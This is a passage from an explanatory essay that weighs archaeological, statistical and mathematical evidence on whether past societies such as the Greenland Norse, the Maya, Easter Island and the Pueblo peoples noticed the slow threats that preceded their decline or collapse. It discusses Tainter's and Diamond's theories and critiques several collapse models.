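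| Left farms on the outer fjords and uplands for the inner fjords | Gave them better fields and neighbours to share work | Put them farther from the seals |

Manuring hayfields had worked for generations in Norway and Iceland, and at first it worked in Greenland. A farmer whose hay was failing would naturally have spread more manure, without knowing that he might be shortening his growing season.

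The climate records do not point to a single cause. Jackson and colleagues emphasise cooling from the mid-thirteenth century, after a series of volcanic eruptions that included Samalas in Indonesia in 1257. In *Prolonged drying trend coincident with the demise of Norse settlement in southern Greenland* (2022), Boyang Zhao and colleagues studied mud from a lake near Norse farms and found little cooling there but a long drying trend. Either change would have meant less hay, which a farmer would have noticed.

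The sea was rising as well. As Greenland's ice sheet grew, its weight pushed the land down and its gravity pulled the sea towards it. In *Sea-level rise in Southwest Greenland as a contributor to Viking abandonment* (2023), Marisa Borreggine and colleagues calculated a rise of up to 3.3 metres during the Norse period. That is about 7 mm a year, far less than the difference between one tide and the next. A family could still have noticed this slow threat if a meadow where their grandparents had cut hay was now under water.

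### Farther and farther for ivory

The Norse paid for iron and other imports largely with walrus ivory. Ruiz-Puerta, Jarrett and colleagues (2024), in *Greenland Norse walrus exploitation deep into the Arctic*, compared DNA from 31 walrus objects with DNA from 100 walruses of known origin. Before about 1120, most of the ivory came from Iceland, east Greenland and the nearest hunting grounds in west Greenland. Fourteen of the later objects came from around the North Water, an area of open sea between northwest Greenland and Canada, but only two of the earlier ones did.

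Only large sailing ships could have reached the North Water. Based on old documents and trials with traditional boats, the team estimates that the voyage took about 30 days out and 15 days back, leaving two to four weeks for hunting before the autumn storms. Those were also the busiest weeks on the farm. If a quarter of the Greenlanders were grown men, a single ship with a crew of 40 would have taken 7 to 11 per cent of the men.

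This resembles Tainter's falling marginal return, since each tusk took more labour than before. The crews must have known how far they were sailing. The DNA can't show whether they went farther because they had killed too many walruses near home or because demand in Europe was strong. Some ivory still came from the nearer grounds after 1120. The Norse may also have bought northern ivory from the Inuit instead of hunting it themselves.

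The Greenlanders would have had far more trouble finding out why the trade was failing. Plague struck Norway in the 1340s, power in Scandinavia shifted to Denmark, and by 1400 traders could get walrus ivory from Russia. German merchants wanted dried fish and wool, which Iceland could supply but Greenland could not. The Greenlanders had no timber for ocean-going ships, so they depended on visitors for both goods and market news. A long-term loss of interest in Greenland would at first have looked to them like a few years without a ship.

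### Did the Norse refuse to change?

Jackson and colleagues argue that the Norse saw themselves as European farmers and chose only remedies that fitted this identity. They never adopted the Inuit harpoon or sealskin clothing, although the two peoples exchanged some objects. The Norse were still building churches in the fourteenth century. Rich farmers controlled the surplus that poorer ones needed in bad years, which may have discouraged people from trying another way of life. Some readers will see the sunk-cost effect here, and the rich farmers' reserves also look like elite insulation.

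The change in diet counts against any simple version of this argument, because people clinging blindly to old habits would not have doubled the share of their food that came from the sea. It is also unclear how much more the Norse could have changed. Inuit hunters learned from childhood to make and use kayaks, harpoons and clothing that their ancestors had improved over many generations. Norse families could not have copied all of this in a few hungry winters, even if they had been willing and the Inuit had been friendly.

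The Greenland Norse could still leave. The last written record of them is of a wedding at Hvalsey church in 1408, and the couple later lived in Iceland. If many others followed gradually, their departure would have left few traces.

The Norse therefore faced several harmful trends, and their behaviour shows that they noticed some of the effects. It's much harder to argue that they failed to act, because their actions seem to have helped for about two centuries after the cooling began, and nobody has shown that a different policy would have kept them in Greenland longer.

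### The Maya and the 208-year drought

Most of the great Maya cities in the southern lowlands lost their kings and their people between about 750 and 900. In his lecture on Edge, Diamond uses the Maya as an example of forgotten experience. He says that droughts struck them every 208 years and that one around 800 finished them off. He argues that they could not have remembered the previous one, in 592, because their writing "just preserved the conquests of kings". Since 592 is 208 years before 800, Diamond may have calculated that date from the cycle.

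The drought cycle is doubtful. The evidence for it comes from Lake Chichancanab in Yucatán, where the mineral gypsum settles in the mud when the lake shrinks. In *Solar Forcing of Drought Frequency in the Maya Lowlands* (2001), David Hodell and colleagues found that gypsum-rich layers recurred about every 208 years, close to a known cycle in the sun's activity. Carleton, Campbell and Collard reanalysed the data in *A reassessment of the impact of drought cycles on the Classic Maya* (2014). They objected that the earlier work had filled gaps between measurements with estimated values and had not properly allowed for uncertainty in the radiocarbon dates. After correcting for these problems, they found no good evidence of a regular cycle.

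Daniel James and colleagues give the most detailed record so far of the Maya droughts in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (2025). They measured oxygen isotopes in a stalagmite, which grows a new layer each year as water drips onto it. These layers are thick enough to separate the wet season from the dry one, whereas lake mud usually blends many years together. Maize depends on wet-season rain, and a yearly average can hide a failure of that rain. The team found eight wet-season droughts between 871 and 1021 that lasted at least three years, the longest of which lasted thirteen.

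Eight droughts in 150 years is about one every 19 years, so a forty-year-old would typically have lived through two. People did not need written records to know that the rains could fail for several years running, so Diamond's explanation does not work for northern Yucatán in this period. The stalagmite record begins too late to test his explanation for most of the southern cities. Also, people who had survived a three-year drought could still have been unprepared for one that lasted thirteen years.

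Maya cities fared very differently. Those in the north stopped putting up monuments and lost their rulers at different times, and Chichén Itzá outlasted its rival Uxmal although both lay in the same dry region. At Lamanai in Belize, beside a large lagoon, people stayed until after the Spanish arrived. Drought alone cannot explain these differences, so a city's water supply, trade, enemies and government must have mattered too. *Links between climatic histories and the rise and fall*, a study of a Pacific chiefdom, points out that gaps in both climate records and archaeology can lead researchers to give the environment too large or too small a role. The Maya are a good example, because stalagmites preserve evidence of droughts but not of failed alliances.

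### Did the Maya leave droughts out of their books?

Diamond's claim about Maya writing rests mainly on stone inscriptions. Kings commissioned these monuments to advertise their ancestors, ceremonies and victories, so they are a poor source of information about harvests, just as nobody could learn the silver content of the denarius from the inscriptions on Roman triumphal arches.

The Maya also wrote books on bark paper, which rots in a tropical climate. Spanish priests burned many of those that remained, most notoriously Diego de Landa in 1562. Only four survive, all probably made after the southern cities fell. They contain ritual and astronomical calendars, and the Dresden Codex has many pictures of the rain god Chaac, along with forecasts of good rains and drought. These forecasts are not a record of past droughts, but they suggest that drought was a normal subject for Maya scribes.

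The lack of drought records in the surviving Maya texts is weak evidence that the Maya kept none. If 200 Maya books had described past droughts, and each had one chance in a thousand of surviving, the probability that none survived would be 0.999^200, or about 82 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with losses on this scale we would probably have no drought records even if the Maya had kept them.

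Their buildings are better evidence. At Tikal, one of the largest southern cities, the Maya built big reservoirs, and in the dry hills around Uxmal they dug cisterns to store rain. They clearly knew they would run short of water every dry season. We might infer from a reservoir's size how long a drought its builders planned for, but they may also have stopped when they ran out of labour or space.

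### From what people did to what they knew

A change in behaviour shows that people were reacting to something, but it rarely shows what they thought it was. Norse farmers who ate more seal may have believed that the climate was getting worse, or they may only have been reacting to a bad hay harvest the summer before. Archaeologists can find the same steady change in the bones whether people understood the long-term trend or, through creeping normality, each generation adjusted only to the conditions it met.

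People who understood a trend might have prepared for conditions that had not yet arrived. For example, Norse farmers might have moved their barns uphill while the sea was still well below them. But archaeologists would need to know that the move came before the flood, and their dates are seldom precise enough. If the radiocarbon dates for the barn and the flood each have a margin of error of 40 years, the margin on the gap between them is about 57 years, or two generations, so a move made before the flood could appear to have come after it.

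A few places have better dates. Tree rings can date the timbers in Pueblo buildings in the American Southwest to a single year. Maya monuments often carry exact dates, so James and colleagues could compare them with a stalagmite that records individual seasons. With that comparison, they can tell whether a city stopped carving monuments during a drought or ten years before it, but not why. The king might have been saving labour for the fields, or he might have lost the power to make people work for him.

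Inferring ignorance from a lack of response is even riskier, because the bones and pollen would look the same whether or not people had noticed the threat. Rich Norse farmers who kept cattle as the winters grew longer may have known what was happening but had enough hay not to worry. An Easter Island clan may have kept felling palms because it expected its neighbours to take whatever it left.

Easter Island may once have had written evidence as well. About two dozen wooden objects survive with signs in a script called rongorongo, which nobody can read. The people most likely to understand it died in the slave raids and epidemics of the 1860s, two centuries after the supposed collapse of their society. Much of what the islanders remembered about their past was lost with them, probably including what their ancestors thought about the palms.

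## Statistical comparison of many societies

Rome, the Maya cities and Easter Island are famous because they ended badly, or seemed to. Someone who studies only such societies can learn what they had in common, but not whether it harmed them, because societies that survived may have had it too. Social scientists call this mistake selection on the outcome.

### What the survivors did

Collapsed societies alone can't show whether ignoring slow threats makes collapse more likely. Suppose that 80 of 100 collapsed societies had ignored a slow threat, but so had 720 of 900 societies that faced similar threats and survived. The share is 80 percent in both groups, so in this example ignoring the threat is not associated with collapse.

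| | Collapsed | Survived | Share that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the threat | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Did not ignore it | 20 | 180 | 10% |

In this example, ignoring the threat made no difference to whether a society collapsed. If only 360 of the survivors had ignored it, about 18 per cent of the societies that ignored a threat would have collapsed, compared with less than 4 per cent of the others. A historian who read only about the 100 collapses would find in both cases that 80 per cent of those societies had ignored a threat.

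Diamond includes some successes, such as Tikopia and Japan, but he picked them himself, so nobody can work out a collapse rate from his cases. Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, objects that theories of collapse have relied on a few "cherry-picked" cases, often islands or other isolated communities (Wismayer, *Humanity's Endgame*).

A larger sample does not help if every society in it fell. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted one curve to the territory of 14 empires, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany. In their model, an empire of size *x* grows or shrinks each year by

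*rx*(1 − e^(*αt*))

where *r* and *α* are positive and *t* is the number of years since the empire's peak. Before the peak, *t* is negative and the empire grows. Afterwards it shrinks. Roman and colleagues interpret the term e^(*αt*) as a growing burden of administration and coordination, and so as a version of Tainter's rising costs.

The curve fits well, but the equation cannot describe an empire that stays large. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out some abrupt losses, which they thought probably came from how historians had recorded the areas. One was the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90 per cent of its territory between 1820 and 1822. Brazil declared independence in 1822, so that loss was real, and a study of collapse should keep sudden losses.

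The evidence for the administrative burden is also weak. Britain's Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, which is close to the rate the model requires. For Nazi Germany, though, the paper measures the burden by the square root of economic output. Germany lost its conquests because Allied armies took them. If the same curve fits both Nazi Germany and Qing China, we cannot use it to determine whether officials or enemies brought down an empire.

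### Do states grow old?

A better method is to compare states that ended at a given age with states that were still standing at that age. Medical researchers use this method, called survival analysis, to study patients. Suppose 60 of 100 new states last a century. If a state's risk of ending does not change with age, 60 per cent of those 60, or 36, should last a second century. If only 24 do, the risk is higher for older states.

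Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and his colleagues applied this method in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). According to *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a Bangladesh Post article by members of the team, they took 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800 from Kemp's Mortality of States dataset (MOROS) and 291 from Seshat, a large databank of world history. In both datasets, a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then stayed high.

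According to Washington State University, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100. But a state's risk of ending levels off as it ages, which is why a few states, such as Byzantium, lasted a thousand years or more.

A state's risk of ending stops rising at the age of 200 years. Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, puts the average life of a state at 326 years, and that of empires larger than a million square kilometres at only 155. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) mistakenly treats 200 years as a typical lifespan.

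Arbesman's earlier study of 42 empires found that an empire's risk of ending did not depend on its age, so a 20-year-old empire was as likely to end as a 200-year-old one. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, points out that Arbesman's study left out every empire after AD 600.

An end date in MOROS may mark a full collapse, a coup, or a change of government such as Rome's move from republic to empire. The team found the same ageing when it left out dynasties, which often end in family disputes. CSER, the Cambridge research centre behind MOROS, has a stricter version in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years, but this still does not separate collapses from conquests. Kemp left out the Maya, Easter Island and the Indus Valley because their dates, or their status as states, were too uncertain. He also used Seshat as a source for MOROS,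 so the agreement between the two databases is weaker confirmation than it seems.

States that lasted only a few years may be missing from both databases because they left few traces. That alone would make young states look safer than they were. The levelling off in risk could also occur while each surviving state weakens. If some states are sturdier than others, the fragile ones end first, and their loss can offset the rising risk among the rest.

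If the ageing is real, something weakens states over about two centuries. The team suggests inequality, conflict between elites, environmental damage and disease in crowded cities, but has not tested these explanations. Worn-out soil and rising administrative costs could produce a similar pattern.

### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Researchers need detailed records from the decades before a society's fall to see it weakening. The Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest left such a record in their building timbers, which can be dated to the year. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses counts of the trees felled each year over eight centuries. Building boomed and slumped several times. During the slumps, communities broke up and people adopted new kinds of architecture and pottery. The study covers five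 of these transformations.

The team looked for critical slowing down, which means that a system takes longer to recover from shocks as it approaches a tipping point. Suppose people fell 100 fewer trees than usual after a bad harvest, and a fraction *a* of each year's shortfall carries over into the next. If *a* is 0.2, the shortfall is 20 trees after one year and 4 after two. If *a* is 0.8, it is 80 trees after one year and still about 11 after ten.

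Slow recovery leaves two signs in the counts. Each year resembles the year before more closely, which statisticians call autocorrelation. The ups and downs also get bigger, because new shocks arrive before people have recovered from the old ones. If random shocks of the same average size arrive every year, the variance of the counts is proportional to

1/(1 − *a*²)

which is about 2.7 times as large when *a* is 0.8 as when it is 0.2.

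Scheffer and colleagues removed the long-term trend from the counts and measured both signs in a moving window, usually 60 years long. Both rose before four of the five transformations. They then compared the rise in autocorrelation with 1,000 randomised series for each period, and estimated that chance alone would produce an overall pattern this strong about four times in a thousand.

The exception was the most dramatic case, in the late 1200s, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region and neither sign had risen steadily beforehand. Scheffer and colleagues blame a severe change in the climate and pressure from outside. The earlier transformations are harder to blame on the weather, because people had come through equally poor conditions before. In the twelfth century, at the end of the period in which the Chacoans built their great houses, building declined before the drought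 began. This fits Tainter's view that their system was already in trouble when the final drought came.

The number of trees people felled is a very indirect measure of how well their society was working, and the team chose the start of each slump by eye. A larger problem is that the team examined only booms that ended in slumps, so the study cannot show how often recovery slowed for decades and no slump followed. Researchers have found similar signs among the first farmers of Europe, but those signs also came before collapses.

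Pueblo villagers could not have calculated an autocorrelation, and they might have noticed the growing violence, for which there is separate evidence, without knowing that a transformation was near. Scheffer and colleagues suspect that the changes were overdue when they came, because the sunk-cost effect kept people committed to their villages and rituals, but the tree counts cannot confirm this.

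### Practice at surviving bad times

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. Like the researchers who tested the crash on Easter Island, they used the number of radiocarbon dates as a rough guide to population. They counted a downturn whenever that number fell clearly below what steady growth would predict. The median downturn lasted 98 years.

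The team gave each downturn two scores. Resistance measures how little the population fell, and resilience how much of the loss it had made up by the end. If *b* is the level at the start, *x* the lowest level and *e* the level at the end, then

resistance = 1 − 2|*b* − *x*| / (*b* + |*b* − *x*|)

resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

A population that falls from 100 to 60 and recovers to 90 scores 0.43 for resistance and 0.6 for resilience.

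Resistance and resilience scores were both higher where downturns were more frequent. Frequency accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors learned more about their land and passed the knowledge on.

The way they calculated frequency may explain part of this result. They numbered each region's downturns in order and divided each number by the downturn's length in years. A region's third downturn therefore has a frequency of 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 6 if it lasted 500, so short downturns tend to count as frequent. A population also has less time to fall in a short downturn, so it could be milder even if nobody had learned anything.

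Riris and colleagues' sample also leaves out studies that reported no downturns, although people in the regions those studies covered may have coped best. For 65 of the 154 downturns, there was no clear evidence of a cause.

Even if the result holds, it doesn't contradict the claim that states age. Riris and colleagues measured how many people lived in a region, regardless of who governed them, and a population can recover after its government has gone.

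### Inequality and rival elites

Kemp himself attributes collapse to inequality. He uses "Goliath" to mean a society in which some people dominate others, largely through violence, to control their energy and labour. As The Irish Times (2025) summarises his argument, prosperity leads to competition for status, private elites capture the state, and disillusioned citizens do not cooperate when drought, disease or invasion comes.

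Kemp's publisher, Penguin, says that inequality, corruption and over-expansion brought down Goliaths "in every case". Even if that is true, we may learn as little from it as from the 80 collapsed societies in the invented example, because Goliaths are unequal by definition, so the ones that lasted a thousand years were unequal too. Inequality could still explain why some fell sooner, if it was higher or rose faster in them.

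In an interview with The Great Simplification (2025), a podcast, Kemp claims that societies become unstable once inequality and hierarchy reach a high level. Researchers could test this, but they would need to measure inequality in many states at many dates, including dates when nothing went wrong. MOROS is not enough for this because it consists mainly of start and end dates. The Pueblo evidence offers some support, since differences in wealth peaked three times in southwestern Colorado and violence peaked after each. But this is one small area, and the climate was also poor for maize when the violence peaked.

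Along with dates, Seshat contains scores for hundreds of societies on traits such as size, hierarchy and infrastructure, so researchers can compare how complex they were. A test of Tainter's theory would also need figures for the benefits of that complexity.

Daniel Hoyer and colleagues have also used Seshat to compare 168 historical crises, and found that the consequences varied widely. Their collection can help explain why some crises did more damage than others, but it cannot show what causes a crisis, because that would require similar data on societies that avoided one.

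*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (Bennett, 2022) emphasises rivalry among elites. Its computer model simulates large states in Africa, Asia and Europe between 1500 BC and AD 1500. Farmers in each state support a class of warriors, who conquer new land. When the state can no longer expand, the warriors keep multiplying. Once the warriors in any region reach 85 per cent of the number it can support, the state splits and the two halves fight a civil war.

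The model matches much of the historical record, including the number of large states and how long they lasted. States in it rise and fall even though all are equally competent and no ruler is more alert to danger than another. But Bennett wrote the civil wars into the rules, so the match shows only that rivalry among elites could have produced the pattern.

### Who lost when states fell?

Kemp says that all past states have ended, but that most ended without their whole society collapsing. He also argues, much as Tainter had suggested, that many people gained when a state did collapse. After Egypt's Old Kingdom fell, for instance, ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common. The *Admonitions of Ipuwer* describes the period as a disaster, but many of its complaints are that poor people now own beds and tombs, while noble ladies have lost their comforts. Kemp calls this the "1 per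 cent view of history", because a small elite wrote most of the surviving accounts and had the most to lose.

Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose central government fell in 1991. A decade later, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30 per cent and infant mortality by 24 per cent, and most measures of welfare had improved even compared with neighbouring countries. But this comparison leaves out the famine of 1992 and the people who died in it. Kemp accepts that collapses can bring violence and mass death. Examples like Egypt and Somalia show that a collapse can leave many people better off, but they don't show how often this happens.

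### Tainter, Diamond or neither

Most of these findings fit more than one theory.

| Finding | Fit with Tainter | Fit with Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| States become more likely to end for about 200 years | Good, if costs build up with age | Good, if environmental damage builds up |
| Recovery slowed before most Pueblo transformations | Good, if people had used up their reserves | Partial: the sunk-cost effect may have delayed change |
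| Populations with frequent downturns coped better | Poor: repeated crises should use up reserves | Good: people prepare better for problems they have met before |
| Inequality weakens a society's response to shocks | Partial: people stop supporting a state that costs them too much | Good: elite insulation |
| Elites multiply until they fight one another | Poor: rising costs of complexity do not start the civil wars | Poor: nobody has to overlook a threat |
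| Some people gain from collapse | Good | Poor |

None of these datasets records whether anyone noticed a threat. Kemp writes that, as far as we can tell, nobody at the time foresaw the end of the Roman or Han empires or of the Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean. He bases this on the surviving evidence in general, not on MOROS, and he says that this evidence leaves out most people. Foreseeing the end of an empire is also much harder than noticing a harmful trend. For example, Valentinian III could know that more taxes would be devastating without knowing that the western empire had only decades left.

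Researchers could try to fill this gap by recording, for each state, whether any surviving text warns of a slow threat, but this would favour long-lived states, which have more time to leave texts. Suppose all states are equally alert, and each decade has a 10 per cent chance of leaving a warning that survives. A state that lasts 50 years then has a 41 per cent chance of leaving at least one, while a state that lasts 300 years has a 96 per cent chance. The long-lived states would look far more attentive even though they were not. A fair comparison would have to count warnings per decade and adjust for how well texts survive in each place, since papyrus lasts better in Egypt's dry sand than bark paper does in a Maya forest.

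## Mathematical models of overuse and collapse

Mathematical models let researchers explore how history might have gone under different conditions, such as faster-growing trees or more cautious chiefs on Easter Island. A researcher writes rules for how people and resources affect each other, then changes one rule and compares the results. Models are therefore most useful for asking whether acting would have helped, and much less useful for finding out whether anyone noticed a threat, because the modeller decides in advance what the people in the model can see.

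### Easter Island as predator and prey

Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, treated the islanders as predators and the island's forest and soil as their prey. Their model has two equations:

d*S*/d*t* = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) − *αβLS*

d*L*/d*t* = *L*(*b* − *d* + *φαβS*)

The first equation gives the change in the resource stock, which is natural regrowth minus the harvest. The second gives the change in population, which grows faster when people have more to eat.

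| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | Stock of forest and soil | Starts at 12,000 units |
| *L* | Number of people, all of whom work | Starts at 40 |
| *t* | Time | In decades |
| *r* | Growth rate of the stock when it is far below its limit | 0.04 |
| *K* | Largest stock the island can hold | 12,000 |
| *α* | Harvest per worker for each unit of stock | 0.00001 |
| *β* | Share of work that goes into harvesting | 0.4 |
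| *b* − *d* | Birth rate minus death rate if there were no harvest | −0.1 |
| *φ* | How strongly food raises births or prevents deaths | 4 |

The population is steady when *φαβS* equals 0.1, which happens at a stock of 6,250. The stock is also steady if the population is about 4,790, because people then harvest as much as grows back, about 120 units each decade.

The population grows past 4,790 because it keeps growing as long as the stock is above 6,250, however fast the stock is falling. By the time the stock reaches 6,250, there are about 10,000 people. They harvest 250 units a decade, more than twice what grows back, so the stock keeps falling and the population falls with it. The islanders have in effect been using up a forest that had stood for some 37,000 years before the settlers came.

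If the resource grows back quickly, people live mostly on what it produces each year, so food gets scarcer in step with population growth. Brander and Taylor raised *r* to 0.35 to represent islands with coconut palms, which bear fruit in seven to ten years, whereas Easter Island's palm took at least 40. The population then peaks at 42,245, less than 1 per cent above the level where it settles. They argue that this difference in growth rates is why Easter Island's population crashed and most others in Polynesia did not. The model could also explain why twelve other islands that Polynesians had settled were empty when Europeans arrived. With the values in the table, an island that can hold fewer than 6,250 units of the resource cannot support a lasting population.

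The contrast depends heavily on the palms' growth rate, *r*, and Brander and Taylor say their method of estimating it from the age of palms is very rough. They say that even if *r* were 0.15 or 0.2, the crash would be too small for archaeologists to notice.

The model's results also depend on the date of settlement. Brander and Taylor put it at about AD 400, which gives a population that peaks about 900 years later and falls to about 3,800 by 1722. But Polynesians probably arrived closer to 1250. If the same 40 settlers land then, the equations give about 2,600 people in 1722, close to what European visitors estimated, and the population is still growing. So even if the model is right about how people and palms interacted, with the later date it does not predict a crash before Europeans came. Ancient DNA has since ruled out the severe crash the model was meant to explain.

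### People who cannot look ahead

In Brander and Taylor's model of Easter Island, everyone spends 40 per cent of their working time harvesting the forest, whether it is full or nearly gone. Brander and Taylor assume that people do as well as they can "at a point in time", and that anyone may use the forest for free. Citing the model as proof that the islanders lacked foresight is therefore circular, because their lack of foresight is one of its assumptions.

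The equations would also be the same if the islanders had understood the problem perfectly but expected their neighbours to cut any trees they spared. Brander and Taylor think individuals may not have noticed the loss, since by their calculation the forest shrank by no more than 5 per cent in a typical lifetime of about 30 years. That figure is consistent with the equations if the loss is measured against the original stock, but the palms around Rano Aroi seem to have vanished in only about a century. Even people who noticed had little reason to replant, since they would probably have died before the new palms matured.

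Brander and Taylor also consider whether the islanders could have changed their rules. Drawing on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources, they say reform is most likely when people agree on a correct explanation of the problem. Farmers who wrongly blame exhausted soil on a lack of rain, for example, may hold more rain dances. Brander and Taylor concede that some Polynesian islands might have done better than others because they had different institutions, rather than different kinds of palm.

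The model can still help show what foresight might have achieved. Regrowth is never more than 120 units a decade, and each person needs 0.025 units a decade to keep the population steady, so the island could support at most 4,800 people in the long run, which is almost exactly the resting point. Planning could have prevented the rise to 10,000 and the fall that followed, but the island still could not have supported more people permanently.

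They would also have had to act very early. The population in the model passes 4,800 when about 84 per cent of the stock is left and people have about 60 per cent more food than they need to keep their numbers steady. A chief would have had trouble persuading anyone to have a smaller family while there was so much spare food.

Dalton, Coats and Taylor write in *Economics and the Easter Island Metaphor* that economists later became interested in adding conflict, customs and new technology to the model. Roman complains that such work made the models more complicated without making them fit the archaeology better.

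### Staying because of the houses

The islanders in Brander and Taylor's model have nowhere else to go. The Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest could move, but some stayed in their villages as resources ran short. *Sunk-Cost Effects Made Ancient Societies Vulnerable to Collapse* (Janssen, Kohler and Scheffer, 2003) suggests that people were reluctant to leave places they had put so much work into.

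Suppose a family expects to grow 60 baskets of maize a year at home or 100 in another valley, but would lose the equivalent of 20 baskets a year by moving. It should move, because it would still have 80 baskets instead of 60. The work its grandparents put into the village should not affect the decision, except where that work is still useful. But if the family values staying at an extra 30 baskets a year because of that work, it will not leave until the harvest at home drops below 50.

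A delay like this can do lasting damage. Baller, at Arizona State University, sets out the part of the model that describes the resource, leaving out the sunk costs:

d*R*/d*t* = *gR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *c*·*H*·*R*/(*R* + *h*) + *i*

Here *R* is the local resource, *g* is its growth rate and *K* is its upper limit. *H* is the number of people in the settlement, *c* is the most that one person can use, and *h* is the resource level at which a person uses half of *c*. *i* stands for supplies from elsewhere.

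If *g*, *K* and *c* are all 1, *h* is 0.1 and almost none of the resource comes from elsewhere, the land can support a population *H* of up to about 0.30, in arbitrary units. With slightly more people, the resource crashes almost to nothing. It recovers only when *H* falls below about 0.10, so the population has to shrink by about two-thirds. A few families leaving before the crash could have prevented it.

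Janssen and colleagues offer archaeological evidence that Pueblo villages lasted longer than small hamlets when resources ran short. The sunk-cost effect would predict this, since villagers had usually built more. But villages may also have had better land, stronger defences or more trading partners, which in the model means a larger *i*. Staying could also have been sensible because a family that left a solid house would have to build a new one.

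In *Maize, Construction, and Population Changes*, Bird, Bocinsky and Kohler (2021) compare changes in the area where maize could grow with tree-ring dates for buildings, to see whether people kept building, or even built more, as the land became less productive. Continued building would be stronger evidence than staying put, because people can still decide not to put up a new building. Even then, archaeologists would need to know what the buildings were for, since a village short of food might sensibly build a granary.

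Janssen and Scheffer (2004) use sunk costs to explain why overuse seems more common in ancient societies that built larger structures. That pattern may exist partly because large ruins are easier to find and attract more study.

Janssen and colleagues say they are not offering a universal theory of collapse. Unlike Diamond's creeping normality, their explanation can apply even if the villagers knew exactly how bad their harvests were. In that case, better records would not have persuaded them to leave.

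### A cushion for the rich

Everyone in these models is equally rich. Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay added a rich class in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (2014). Their model tracks commoners, elites, nature and stored wealth. Only commoners work, turning nature into wealth that both groups live off. Each member of the elite normally consumes *κ* times as much as a commoner.

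When wealth falls below a threshold, everyone's consumption shrinks in the same proportion. Commoners start to die of hunger at once, because they had only enough to live on. Elites don't start to die until wealth has fallen to 1/*κ* of the threshold. If *κ* is 10 and wealth falls by 5 per cent a year while the threshold stays the same, that takes another 45 years. Motesharrei and colleagues suggest that this delay lets elites carry on as usual while disaster approaches.

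The equations in HANDY give less support than they seem to for the claim that wealth delays elites' response to shortage, because elites in the model cannot respond at all. The amount of nature each commoner uses up depends on a fixed rate, and *κ* is fixed too. If elites went hungry at the same time as commoners, they would die sooner, but they still would not order anyone to harvest less. A test of elite insulation would have to let elites cut the harvest once they felt the shortage, and then vary how long their wealth protected them.

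Other features of the model also make elites look harmful. Its elites do no useful work, so it has no place for the administrators who, according to Tainter, manage shortages. Stored wealth never spoils in the model, although much of what people in a farming society live on is grain, which does spoil. Motesharrei and colleagues did not fit the model to any particular society's records. Even without elites, the society in the model collapses if people use up nature fast enough.

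*Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) presents a model in which people can respond to inequality. In each round, several factions choose whether to cooperate or rebel. Those that cooperate pool their resources and share them according to power, so the strongest factions get steadily stronger. Rebels lose resources but gain power. Once a weak faction rebels, the others have less to share, and more of them may rebel too. The state can therefore stay calm for a long time and then collapse suddenly, and it is least stable when its leaders are most powerful.

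Lawson and Oak's factions are short-sighted too. Each does whatever benefits it most in the current round, assuming the others will not change their minds. The leading faction never gives up part of its share to prevent a revolt. Lawson and Oak acknowledge that real people may have longer-term goals, but represent these only as biases and random changes in how factions decide.

### Empty mines or too many officials?

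Tainter's theory says that returns fall as a society becomes more complex. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, produced a similar curve by letting a society use up its resources. The simplest version of their model has a resource *R* that does not grow back and an economy *E* that lives on it:

d*R*/d*t* = −*pRE*

d*E*/d*t* = *pRE* − *qE*

Production is *pRE*, and *q* is the rate at which the economy wears out. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, the economy grows until four-fifths of the resource has gone, and then shrinks. (The paper gives these two numbers the other way round, but the economy would then shrink from the start.)

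Suppose the resource starts at 1 and the economy at 0.01. The economy reaches a size of 0.3 twice, once while growing and once while shrinking. About 61 per cent of the resource is left the first time and about 3 per cent the second. The economy therefore produces one-eighteenth as much the second time, even though it is the same size.

A fuller version adds pollution and a "bureaucracy" that includes the army, the nobility and the priests. The bureaucracy draws on the economy but also makes production slightly more efficient. In this version, decline is usually faster than growth, because the bureaucracy keeps draining the economy after the resource has stopped replenishing it.

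Bardi and colleagues say their results support Tainter, but the results also weaken his case. In the simple version of their model, which counts officials as part of the economy, returns fall only because the resource runs out, so a hill-shaped curve alone does not show that complexity caused a decline. They found a similar curve for American whaling between 1820 and 1880 when they compared the sperm oil brought home with the capacity of the whaling ships. Overhunting could produce that curve without any increase in administration.

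People in this model cannot plan either. Bardi and colleagues say that only "an intelligent control able to plan for the future" could prevent overuse from ending in collapse, and that their model does not include one. They add that societies have rarely, if ever, used such control, but they do not discuss successes such as Tikopia's.

Modellers can also represent planning by changing a model's settings, as in World3, the computer model behind the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*. In its standard run, industrial output peaks and then declines in the twenty-first century. Roman notes that one scenario reaches a steady state with little loss of life, but only with settings that would require drastic action on pollution and population growth in the real world. This suggests that early action could work, but because the modellers chose the settings, it does not show that anybody would take such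 action.

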